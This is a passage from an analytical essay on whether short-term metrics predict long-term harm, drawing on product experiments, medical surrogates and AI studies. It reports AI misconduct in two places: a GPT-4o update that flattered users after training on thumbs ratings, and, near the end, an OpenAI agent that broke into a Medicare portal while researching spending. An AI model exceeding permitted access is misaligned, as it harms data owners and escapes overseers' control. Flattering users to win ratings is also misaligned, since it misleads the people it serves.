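The right multiplier for an early effect depends on the metric, so the factor of three from the Pandora experiment may not suit other metrics. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports on a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening again took more than a year to stabilize, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. Workshop participants from social media said that the effect of a ranking change on daily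 active users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If that effect follows a simple exponential curve, it reaches about 28% of its final size by the end of a 14-day experiment.

Goli and colleagues also checked what Pandora would have concluded without random assignment. Some listeners hear more advertisements than others anyway, because advertisers pay to reach particular ages and cities. Comparisons based on this variation overstated how much advertising reduced listening, even after standard adjustments for differences between listeners. They also linked more advertising to fewer paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more advertising increased subscriptions, presumably because subscribers pay to avoid the advertisements.

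These were estimates of advertising's effect on listeners, not predictions from a surrogate index, so they don't directly measure how often an index gets the sign wrong. But they show that confounding can remain even with a great deal of data and careful adjustment, which is also a problem for an index learned from older records.

### Where the sign has reversed

Most of the 26 experts at the 2026 workshop did not consider sign reversals a common problem. Microsoft researchers, whom Sigerson and colleagues cite, could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. At Pinterest, notification badges raised daily users by 7% soon after the experiment began, but by only 2.5% in the long run.

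The experts said reversals are more likely in three areas. Two are content quality and relevance, and aggressive monetisation in games, which earns a studio more at first but drives players away. The third is pricing, particularly for goods such as a night's accommodation, where a price's effect can depend on how many days remain before the stay.

A Facebook experiment on content quality is the clearest example of a surrogate paradox among these experiments. Facebook's ranking algorithm contained terms that lowered the position of poor-quality posts, and the company removed some of these terms for a randomly chosen group of users. The most important terms concerned clickbait and "adsfarm" pages. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that these users were more active by most measures after one month, seeing about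 0.4% more posts, for example, but less active than other users after two years.

A company that judged this change by one month of activity would have removed the quality terms for everyone. Activity in the first month was an autosurrogate, an early measurement of the long-term outcome itself, yet it did not predict the later decline. The one-month result comes from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a later book. The account does not give the size of the decline or say when the effect changed sign, so outsiders cannot tell whether a three-month or six-month experiment would have been long enough.

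The likely mechanism is the kind of bypass described earlier. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately, but repeated disappointment may make people less inclined to return. Bing found a similar pattern in an experiment that deliberately showed people less relevant results. At first they put more effort into rephrasing their searches, which could look like greater engagement, but they gradually lost confidence in the search engine and came back less often.

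Facebook also tested a filter that sent people only the notifications most relevant to them. Sigerson and colleagues report that time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. The early fall was expected because fewer notifications give people fewer immediate reasons to open the app. People may have paid more attention to the remaining notifications once they were usually worth reading.

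YouTube had a similar result when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. YouTube would probably have rejected the change after a two-week test. Even the average over the first 63 days might have been negative, because it would have included the early losses.

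The Facebook filter and the YouTube demotion were good changes that looked bad at first, which is the reverse of the surrogate paradox. But the same evidence is a reason not to undo them. If YouTube had started with the demotion in place and tested removing it, watch time would probably have risen for a few weeks and then fallen below the control group's.

Engagement can still be a useful surrogate despite these cases. Cunningham and colleagues report that people given chronological feeds spent less time on platforms and were less likely to stay, and that these effects persisted for months or years. Ranking by predicted engagement therefore seems to increase retention as well as immediate use. Engagement is more likely to mislead when a change raises it by lowering quality, and many participants in their workshop had found that low-quality posts attracted more engagement. A team can often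 tell in advance that it is testing such a change, and has good reason to run that experiment for longer.

### What the archive leaves out

It is hard to say how rare sign reversals are, because companies don't choose their long-run experiments at random. Teams usually stop ordinary experiments early if the effects are very large, whether good or bad. Obviously harmful treatments are especially likely to end early, so companies have more evidence about how well surrogates predict benefits than about how well they predict harms, as Sigerson and colleagues note. Analysts who use the same fitted line for both assume the relationship is symmetrical.

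Early stopping mainly removes treatments that look bad in the short term, some of which would have turned out well, as YouTube's demotion did. The opposite error is hard to detect because, when a feature looks good after two weeks, the company normally gives it to everyone, including the control group. If the feature later drives people away, overall use may fall, but the company can no longer find the cause by comparing users with and without the feature.

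Suppose a company launches 100 features in a year, and four of them do harm in the long run. If it keeps control groups for five features chosen at random, there is an 81% chance that it misses all four. In practice, companies reserve long-run experiments for their most important changes, whose effects may reverse more or less often than those of other changes. Experts may also keep an experiment going because of doubts that the surrogate doesn't capture.

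Because the outcomes are also noisy, a rule that counts a reversal only when the early and late effects are both statistically significant will miss most small reversals. At Netflix, about 79% of the arms had no significant effect even after 63 days, and some of those arms may have had slightly negative effects.

Published cases are probably biased in the other direction. Workshop participants thought that the literature exaggerates reversals because they make better stories than unsurprising results. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and call for a catalogue of both ordinary and major changes in treatment effects over time.

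For now, the evidence that reversals are rare is largely the judgement of people who have seen many unpublished experiments. Their experience deserves some weight, especially for small changes to familiar products. But it mostly concerns activity, retention and revenue, which companies can measure for every user, rather than failures that affect a few dozen people in a million.

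## Short-term signals and later harm in AI products

A surrogate that has predicted well for years can stop predicting well once people try to raise it. The clickbait advertisement described earlier is one example, because it gets clicks without creating the interest that made clicks predict purchases. Athey and colleagues see a similar problem in "teaching to the test", which raises pupils' scores without raising the long-run benefit that the scores stand for.

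Sigerson and colleagues call this "metric gaming" and give an example from a workshop participant. Suppose a company's past experiments show that features which raise engagement at 7 days tend to raise it at 60 days. A team with a 7-day target could meet it by sending everyone a notification every seven days. People would then open the app on day 7 because of the notification, and the past relationship between 7-day and 60-day engagement would no longer apply to them.

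### How a good proxy turns bad

Suppose features can add active days in two ways, by being useful and by nagging. An active day added by usefulness raises retention by 1 point, and one added by nagging lowers it by 2 points. If the two vary independently from feature to feature, a line fitted through the company's experiments (leaving out sampling noise) has

slope = [Var(useful days) − 2 × Var(nagging days)] / [Var(useful days) + Var(nagging days)].

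At first the team mostly tries to build useful things. Across features, the standard deviation is 0.02 for useful days and 0.01 for nagging days, so the slope is 0.4 points of retention per active day, and active days are a reasonable surrogate. Then the team notices that nagging adds active days and gets better at it, until both standard deviations are 0.02 and the slope is −0.5. On average, the features that add the most active days now harm retention the most, but a company that still relies on the old slope of 0.4 will be most eager to launch them.

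This process happens on a much larger scale when developers train an AI model. In reinforcement learning, they give the model a prompt, score its responses with one or more reward signals, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. They repeat this for far more responses than the number of features a product team could test. If flattery raises the score, the model will become more flattering, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

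### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how this got through testing. (Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user.)

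The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

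Before launch, the company ran the model through its usual test questions, where it generally did well. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before release, thought that it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, so the company had only a few testers' unease to weigh against the good results, and it decided to launch.

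Thumbs ratings were part of both what the training maximised and what the A/B test measured. A good test result therefore showed that the training had worked, but it was poor evidence that the model had improved in any other way.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

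In this case, the proxy missed a harm. This may also have been a surrogate paradox, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI published neither the A/B test results nor any measurement of the update's effects on people. The miss had little to do with the harm appearing late, since some testers had noticed a problem before launch and the company recognised it within three days. A longer A/B test with the same metrics might well have continued to show good results.

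In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. In its later account, the company also committed to treating problems with personality or honesty as possible reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even when an A/B test looks good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. The problem has taken a long time to fix, and in October 2026 OpenAI was still putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict people when they are wrong, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*.

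### Flattering answers and the willingness to apologise

Experiments can test whether the answers that earn better ratings also leave people worse off, which the GPT-4o episode could not show. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy was. Across 11 models, AI affirmed people's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

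They then ran two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people read a written dispute and either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI response, then answered questions as if they had asked for the advice themselves. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. The table shows how the sycophantic group's average answers differed from the other group's.

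| | Written dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, putting things right or changing one's own behaviour. People in the sycophantic groups also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that used quality ratings, trust or willingness to return as its surrogate would have picked the sycophantic model.

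In this randomised comparison, the effects on the proxy and the outcome had opposite signs, but the outcome was an intention that people reported straight after reading or chatting. Nobody checked whether they apologised later. Whether less willingness to apologise is a harm is also a matter of judgement. It probably is for the written disputes, because other people had agreed that the person was in the wrong. For the live conversations, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had little to apologise for.

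The researchers also found that sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view, which may be an early sign of the problem. A developer could count such mentions in its logs within hours, without asking users how they feel about the answer.

### Practice scores and exam scores

A mathematics trial at a large high school in Turkey provides a clearer case, because it measured what pupils could do. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some pupils an AI tutor for practice and later took it away (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). The trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

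One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The table compares both AI groups with the textbook group, using figures from Fan's (2026) review of the evidence on AI and learning, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*.

| | Practice problems, with AI | Exam, without AI |
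|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | no detectable difference |

In a randomised trial of GPT Base, the proxy and the outcome moved in opposite directions. This is because a practice score measures what the pupil can do when they work with a textbook, but with GPT Base it measures what the pupil and the chatbot can do together. Pupils who solve eight problems out of ten with the chatbot probably know less than pupils who solve the same number alone, so surrogacy fails. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch".

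Practice scores ranked the two AI tutors correctly, since GPT Tutor did better than GPT Base both in practice and in the exam. A company that only tested versions of its tutor against each other could therefore find practice scores a good surrogate and never learn that one version was worse than no AI. Even the better version, which raised practice scores greatly, produced no detectable gain in the exam.

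### Does AI help always cost skill?

Other trials have found that AI assistance improves what people can do without it. In a 211-participant trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026), which Fan summarises, access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Kumar and others (2026) had 968 people practise empathetic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations. In both cases, a company that judged the product by how well people performed while using it would probably have been right to launch.

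Other studies have found results like the Turkish one. In trials with 1,222 participants, a team led by another Liu (not the one behind the kidney study) found that assistance improved immediate performance but reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. This is one of the few results here that a two-week experiment would have missed only because it ended too soon.

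Fan thinks the results depend on how much of the thinking learners do themselves. Products that give answers tend to do worse than products that give hints or comment on the learner's own attempt. Fan's explanation is plausible, but researchers have mostly randomised which product people use, not how they use it. The trial participants who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

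Research reviews also show how easy it is to mistake assisted performance for learning. One meta-analysis cited by Fan found a large average gain from ChatGPT, but the evidence for lasting skill was much less certain in reviews that separated it from immediate performance. In another review, only 21% of the 56 studies had enough participants to meet a minimum standard of statistical power.

Fan mainly argues that AI companies can't see the outcome in their ordinary data. Logs record which tasks people bring to an assistant and what they get back, but not what those people can do without it. Even after watching its users for five years, a company might not know this unless it tested some of them without the tool. Some learning platforms have such tests built in. On one platform, with 3.2 million recorded interactions, students spent less time on problems ChatGPT could solve after it was released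 in 2022. Their scores rose in unsupervised work but fell in supervised tests of what they remembered. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

### Coding help and the ability to find mistakes

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers, mostly freelance or professional developers, up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

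The group with AI took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Anthropic, the company where Tamkin works, equates to nearly two letter grades. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. This matters for later harm because a programmer who is worse at finding errors is less likely to catch the ones an AI makes.

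Speed was a poor proxy for the harm in this experiment. It did not significantly improve, so the main result does not show speed improving while quiz scores fell. An earlier pilot with 20 people did show that pattern, with the AI group significantly faster and significantly worse on the quiz. But many people in the pilot's control group had lost time on Python syntax unrelated to the library, and the researchers expected such a small pilot to exaggerate the effect.

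Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Seven people asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors. Four others started with questions but ended up letting the AI write all the code. Both groups took 22 minutes on average, but the first scored 65% on the quiz and the second 35%. The groups are small and people chose their own way of working, so the assistant may not have caused the difference. A company that recorded only completion times would miss the gap in scores, but also recording what people asked for would give it a reason to investigate.

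Participants also seem to have had some awareness of the effect on their learning. Those without AI said they had learned more, although both groups reported enjoying the task. A company that asked users only whether they liked the product would miss this difference, but asking what they had learned might help reveal it.

### Faster coding, messier code

The previous studies lasted from about an hour to a few weeks. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed whole software projects for months. The researchers matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding agent, between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They then used the matched projects, and adopters that had not yet started using Cursor, to estimate how the adopters would have changed without it, and compared this with how they did change.

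In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as expected. After two months the gain had disappeared. The averages over the whole period after adoption were:

| | Change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +28.6% |
| Separate changes submitted (commits) | +2.6%, not significant |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |

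The rise in output was brief, but the increases in warnings and complexity persisted, leaving code that was harder to maintain. A manager who judged Cursor by its first month would have expected the higher output to last.

He and colleagues argue that the worse code was a major reason why the speed gain faded. By their own estimates, this seems to be only part of the reason. Complexity would have to increase roughly threefold, or warnings fivefold, to cancel the gain from Cursor, and the actual increases were far smaller. Some projects probably stopped using Cursor, as the researchers acknowledge. Warnings may also have risen mostly because there was more code to check. Once the researchers accounted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%.

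This is better evidence than a simple association, because the researchers compared each project with its own past and with similar projects. But teams chose whether to adopt Cursor, and the ones that did may have been about to change in other ways. Warnings and complexity are also proxies for future faults and expensive repairs, which the study did not measure. Coding agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so current ones may produce a different pattern.

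### Rare conversations that users like

The harms described so far all show up in averages. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for rarer harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to read the conversations and flag those that might undermine people's judgement. In some, the assistant confirmed a delusion, for example that an organised conspiracy was targeting the user. In others, people asked it to decide who was right in a quarrel, or sent a partner messages it had written.

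The most common severe problem was the risk of a distorted view of reality, which the researchers found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it. In 0.018%, they had followed the assistant's advice and done something that didn't reflect their own values, and many said they regretted it. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

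In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderately or severely risky received a thumbs-up more often than average. This association may not be causal, since risk varied by topic and people may be more generous with their ratings when they talk about their personal lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderately or severely risky, the highest rate of any topic, compared with less than 1% in software development. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make a causal explanation more plausible, because random assignment to a more agreeable model raised the ratings.

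Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers train on human judgements and then use to score an assistant's responses during training. On a set of artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the response more likely to undermine the user's judgement, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Training an assistant to score well on such a model could therefore make these conversations more common.

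These findings raise a doubt about OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. People who sent a message written by an AI often regretted it immediately, so a later survey could detect that regret. But most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, and some thanked the assistant for opening their eyes. They might still rate the assistant highly a year later.

### How large an experiment each harm needs

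Some of these harms are easy to detect if the experiment measures them. Every participant has a quiz score, for example, so each one provides some information about a drop in the average. But when a harm is rare, almost every participant is recorded as a zero. The table uses the earlier rule of thumb, 16σ²/δ², to estimate how large each group must be for an 80% chance of detecting the harm. For the rare events, the harm to detect is a doubling of the rate in the middle column, and σ² is the average of the two groups' variances.

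| Harm | Size or usual rate | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quiz score after AI coding help | 0.74 standard deviations | about 30 people |
| Severe risk of a distorted view of reality | 0.076% of conversations | about 32,000 conversations |
| Actions that did not reflect the user's values | 0.018% of conversations | about 130,000 conversations |
| Severe loss that comes to light within 14 days (invented example) | 1 in a million users | about 24 million users |

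The figures for conversations are somewhat optimistic, because one person may have several conversations and the AI models that flag them make mistakes. If a model wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, false alarms would make up 0.05% of conversations, about two-thirds of the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found in total. Even so, a large AI company has enough conversations to run such a comparison within a day or two, provided the harm is visible in the text.

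The severe losses in the last row are much harder to study. Even with 24 million users in each group, the company would count only the 5% of losses that come to light during the experiment.

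## Why surrogates for rare, late failures are hard to validate

A company that can't count severe losses in a two-week experiment could try to predict them from something it can count, such as completed tasks. It would first need evidence that the prediction works. Medical statisticians such as Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs look for this evidence at two levels.

An individual-level association means that people with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes. Researchers can show this with any good set of records, experimental or not. A trial-level association means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Researchers need several randomised trials that measured both effects to show this. They usually report it as R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that is explained by the surrogate effects.

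*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* compares two surrogates from breast cancer research:

| Surrogate | Outcome | Trials (patients) | Individual level | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer left at surgery, after drug treatment | Event-free survival | 12 (11,955) | Hazard ratio 0.44 | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) |
| Disease-free survival | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | Correlation 0.90 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |

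Patients with no cancer left at surgery went on to relapse or die at less than half the rate of other patients. Yet a drug's effect on the share of such patients barely predicted its effect on event-free survival. Bypasses and common causes could explain this, and so could the doctors' behaviour. If doctors treat patients with remaining cancer more aggressively after surgery, those patients may catch up. Similarly, if a software company restored confirmation requests for users who kept reversing an assistant's actions, a feature that caused more reversals might not cause more losses.

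The second surrogate is valuable because it saves years of waiting. About 20% of patients had relapsed or died after six years, while it took 13 years for 20% to die. But researchers could establish the surrogate's value only because eight trials had recorded deaths as well as relapses.

Trial-level evidence can also go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, effects on progression-free survival (the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies) predicted effects on overall survival almost perfectly across 10 trials, with an R² of 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. By then doctors had more drugs to give after the first treatment failed, and those drugs also affected how long patients lived.

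### How many trials, and how many deaths

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care accepts a surrogate if the lower end of the confidence interval for the trial-level correlation is at least 0.85. Even disease-free survival in the table would miss this threshold, since its R² of 0.67 corresponds to a correlation of 0.82. By the usual formula for such intervals, seven trials would need an observed correlation of 0.98 to pass, and thirty would need 0.93. These figures don't account for sampling error within each trial.

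That error is large when few patients have the outcome. Wheaton, Papanikos and colleagues (2021), in *Using Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Methods to Incorporate Real World Evidence*, studied seven colorectal cancer trials of drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply. For each trial, they hid the effect on survival and predicted it from that trial's effect on tumour growth and the other trials' results. The prediction intervals were typically 2.9 times as wide as the intervals from measuring survival directly. Adding seven non-randomised comparisons reduced this to 1.8 times, but such comparisons can be confounded.

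Wheaton and colleagues point out that surrogates are becoming harder to validate as treatments improve. With fewer deaths and smaller groups of patients, the effect on survival is more uncertain, so researchers may be unable to validate even a good surrogate. The problem is far more extreme for an AI assistant that causes 20 severe losses per million users a year.

### Few medical surrogates have this evidence

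The FDA's table of surrogates might seem to list markers that have passed such tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that, according to officials, ordinary approvals based on a surrogate usually rest, at a minimum, on meta-analyses of clinical trials that link the marker to patients' outcomes.

*Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), a review in JAMA led by Joshua Wallach of Emory University, looked for those meta-analyses. It covered 37 markers that the table lists for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 (59%), the reviewers found no meta-analysis that compared effects on the marker with effects on any clinical outcome. They found at least one for each of the other 15, but few of these meta-analyses reported strong evidence.

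Outsiders cannot check most of these markers because they lack a meta-analysis. A marker without one may still be good, and the FDA may have seen unpublished trial data. The Federation of American Scientists adds that drug developers treat a marker's inclusion in the table as a sign that the FDA accepts it, whatever the evidence.

Surrogates for cancer drugs are also often poorly validated. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counts about 194 uses of surrogates since 1992. About a third were the FDA's first use of that surrogate in that type of cancer, and in those cases the link to survival was often weak or absent. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 appraisals of cancer drugs by NICE, which advises the British health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals discussed 37 surrogates but gave a measure of association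 with the final outcome for only six. The reported correlations between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome ranged from 0.40 to 0.95.

Medicine has had decades of trials, regulators who can demand data, and outcomes that affect a large share of patients. Software companies can run more experiments, and Athey and colleagues hope researchers will use repeated studies to build a "library" of surrogate indices. Each entry would be the smallest set of early measurements that had matched a long-term outcome across several studies. This looks feasible for employment programmes, but the experiments would have to be enormous for severe losses caused by AI assistants.

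### Validating an index for the assistant

In the invented example from the start, the treatment group's assistant acts without asking for confirmation. Its users complete 4% more tasks, and their severe losses rise from 20 to 40 per million users a year. Suppose a company with 100 million users fits a surrogate index to records from before the feature existed. Those records would include about 2,000 severe losses a year, so the company could estimate the individual-level association between the surrogates and severe losses fairly precisely.

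Suppose that, in the data used to build the index, each 1% increase in completed tasks around the average level of use goes with 0.5 fewer losses per million, perhaps because experienced users both complete more tasks and read confirmation requests more carefully. A new feature raises completed tasks by 4%, so the index predicts 4 × 0.5 = 2 fewer losses per million. But the feature actually causes 20 more losses per million, because it removes the confirmation requests and users can no longer prevent losses by reading them carefully.

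The next table compares this prediction with what the company would find by counting losses. The standard error is the square root of the total number of losses expected in the two groups.

| | Control | Treatment | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index prediction for the year | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| Losses that come to light within 14 days | 1 | 2 | +1 (1.7) |
| Losses over 12 months | 20 | 40 | +20 (7.7) |

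The company cannot tell from the 14-day count that the index is wrong. If the index were right, the treatment group would have about 0.1 fewer losses in those 14 days, and with a standard error of 1.7, the company could not distinguish that from one more loss. After 12 months, it has about an 80% chance of rejecting the index's prediction of two fewer losses.

So one year-long experiment with two million users could probably show that this index fails. That supports the workshop participants in Sigerson and colleagues, who thought even a few long-run experiments were very useful for checking a surrogate. But if the index had passed that test, the company would know only that it had worked for one feature. To learn whether effects on tasks predict effects on losses, the company needs experiments on many features.

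Thirty experiments of this size would need 60 million users, each followed for a year. The company could put the same people into several experiments at once if the features don't influence one another's effects. That condition is doubtful when one feature lets an assistant make payments and another selects which invoices it reads.

Even 60 million users may not be enough to validate a surrogate. When a feature has no effect, each group still has 20 losses on average, and the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 6.3. If the features' true effects are small compared with this, most of the variation between experiments is noise that no surrogate could predict. The middle column of the table shows the share of the variation that would come from true effects, which is also the R² a perfect surrogate would have.

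| Standard deviation of features' true effects | Real share of variation, 1 million users per group | Users needed in 30 experiments to make half the variation real |
|---|---|---|
| 2 losses per million | 9% | 600 million |
| 5 losses per million | 38% | 96 million |
| 10 losses per million | 71% | 24 million |

In the top row, even a perfect surrogate would show a correlation of only about 0.3. With thirty experiments, the confidence interval would be roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so the company could not tell a perfect surrogate from a useless one. Analysts can subtract the noise, as described earlier, but the corrected estimate is very unreliable when only 9% of the variation is real.

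The bottom row looks more promising because it includes some much more dangerous features. But to validate its surrogate this way, a company would have to leave harmful features switched on for a year. Thirty features as bad as the one in the example would cause 600 additional severe losses among the people testing them. In practice the company would stop these features early, so it would lack full-year data on the features most useful for validation.

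### What the bounds leave open

Without a validated surrogate, the company could use the bounds that Athey and colleagues derived for yes-or-no outcomes. For subscriber retention, these bounds allowed an effect of nearly 80 percentage points in either direction, but they look much tighter for a rare harm.

Suppose the older records imply a rate of 20 losses per million across the whole experiment, the two groups are equal in size, and the feature hardly changes the surrogates. All the losses could be in the treatment group, which would then have 40 per million against none in the control group, or they could all be in the control group. The effect therefore lies between about −40 and +40 per million.

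This range is only 0.008 percentage points wide, but it runs from the feature eliminating severe losses to the feature causing all of them. The index's prediction barely affects the range. If tasks predict 18 losses per million in the treatment group and 20 in the control group, the average is 19 and the range narrows to between −38 and +38, still centred on zero.

The bound also depends on comparability, which is hard to believe here. The control group keeps the old product, so its rate should stay near 20 per million. The average across both groups can then be 20 only if the treatment group's rate is also 20, which would mean the feature has no effect. In the example, the average is 30. The true effect of +20 happens to fall inside the range, but if the treatment group's rate were 100 per million, the effect would be +80, far outside it.

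If the company assumes only that the control group behaves like its past users, the surrogates set no upper limit on losses in the treatment group, but the 14-day count gives a rough one. With two losses in the treatment group, the expected number could be as high as about 6.3, at 95% confidence. If 5% of a year's losses are discovered within 14 days, the yearly rate is at most about 126 per million. That rules out a catastrophe, but not a sixfold increase. The 5% comes from the old product, however, and if only 1% of the new feature's losses are discovered that early, the limit rises to 630 per million.

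### Failures with no precedent in the records

Every severe loss in the older records happened after the assistant asked for confirmation and someone agreed. The records contain no case of the assistant making a payment that nobody had seen, and adding users or improving the prediction model would not provide such a case.

Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop worried about new features whose short-term effects lie far outside the range of past experiments. In the assistant example, the short-term effect would give no warning because a 4% rise in completed tasks is quite ordinary, but the feature produces that rise in a different way from earlier features.

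Medical researchers have the same trouble with drugs that work in new ways. *Hard, harder, hardest* compares four settings, from HIV vaccines, where assessing a surrogate is relatively easy, to drugs for heart disease, where it is very difficult. According to the paper, statistics is of limited use when researchers don't understand the marker well, know little about the treatment's side effects, or have to wait a long time for its full effect on the marker. They then have to rely more on laboratory and clinical studies of how the treatment works. All three conditions could easily apply to a new AI feature.

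The paper also describes a clever remedy from vaccine research that shows what rarity does to a good design. Researchers would like to know what immune response the infected people in the placebo group would have had to the vaccine. At the end of the trial, they vaccinate the placebo recipients who stayed uninfected and measure their response. They already know the distribution of responses among everyone in the vaccine group, so they can find the missing one by subtraction:

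share among the infected = [share among everyone − share among the uninfected × P(uninfected)] / P(infected).

A software company could easily copy this by switching the feature on for its control group after a year. But with 20 losses per million, the last step of the calculation divides by 0.00002, which multiplies any sampling error by 50,000. An error of 0.05 percentage points, roughly what a million users would give, becomes 2,500 percentage points, even though the share being estimated must lie between 0 and 100%.

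The harm would not show up in the surrogate either. Even if the 20 additional people who suffer a severe loss all did so on the first day and never used the assistant again, average completed tasks would fall by 0.002%, and the smallest change the experiment can reliably detect is 0.4%.

Short experiments also over-represent very active users and may leave out anyone who doesn't open the product during the test, as Sigerson and colleagues note. Someone who checks an assistant once a month may be especially slow to notice a forged invoice.

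### The product changes before the outcome arrives

A year-long experiment measures the effect of a single treatment only if the treatment stays the same all year. Sigerson and colleagues report that companies often keep refining a feature during a long experiment, so the result reflects a sequence of treatments. Algorithms that learn from new data also change without an engineer changing them. The workshop left open how to estimate the effect of the final version or of any single refinement.

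Suppose the company replaces the model behind its assistant every three months. In the 12-month experiment, each model would account for about five losses in the control group and ten in the treatment group. The difference of five has a standard error of 3.9, so the company could not show that any particular model had increased losses. It could still show that the feature had increased losses across all four models combined. But if it launched the feature with a fifth model, it would have to assume that this model fails about as often as the others.

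Keeping one model for the whole year would make the results easier to interpret but less useful, because by the end users would probably have moved on to a model with different weaknesses.

### Harm that nobody has found yet

The example so far assumes that someone eventually counts every loss. An incident in Australia shows that this can take a long time, even when the harm happens within hours and the developer has the records.

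On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
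|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

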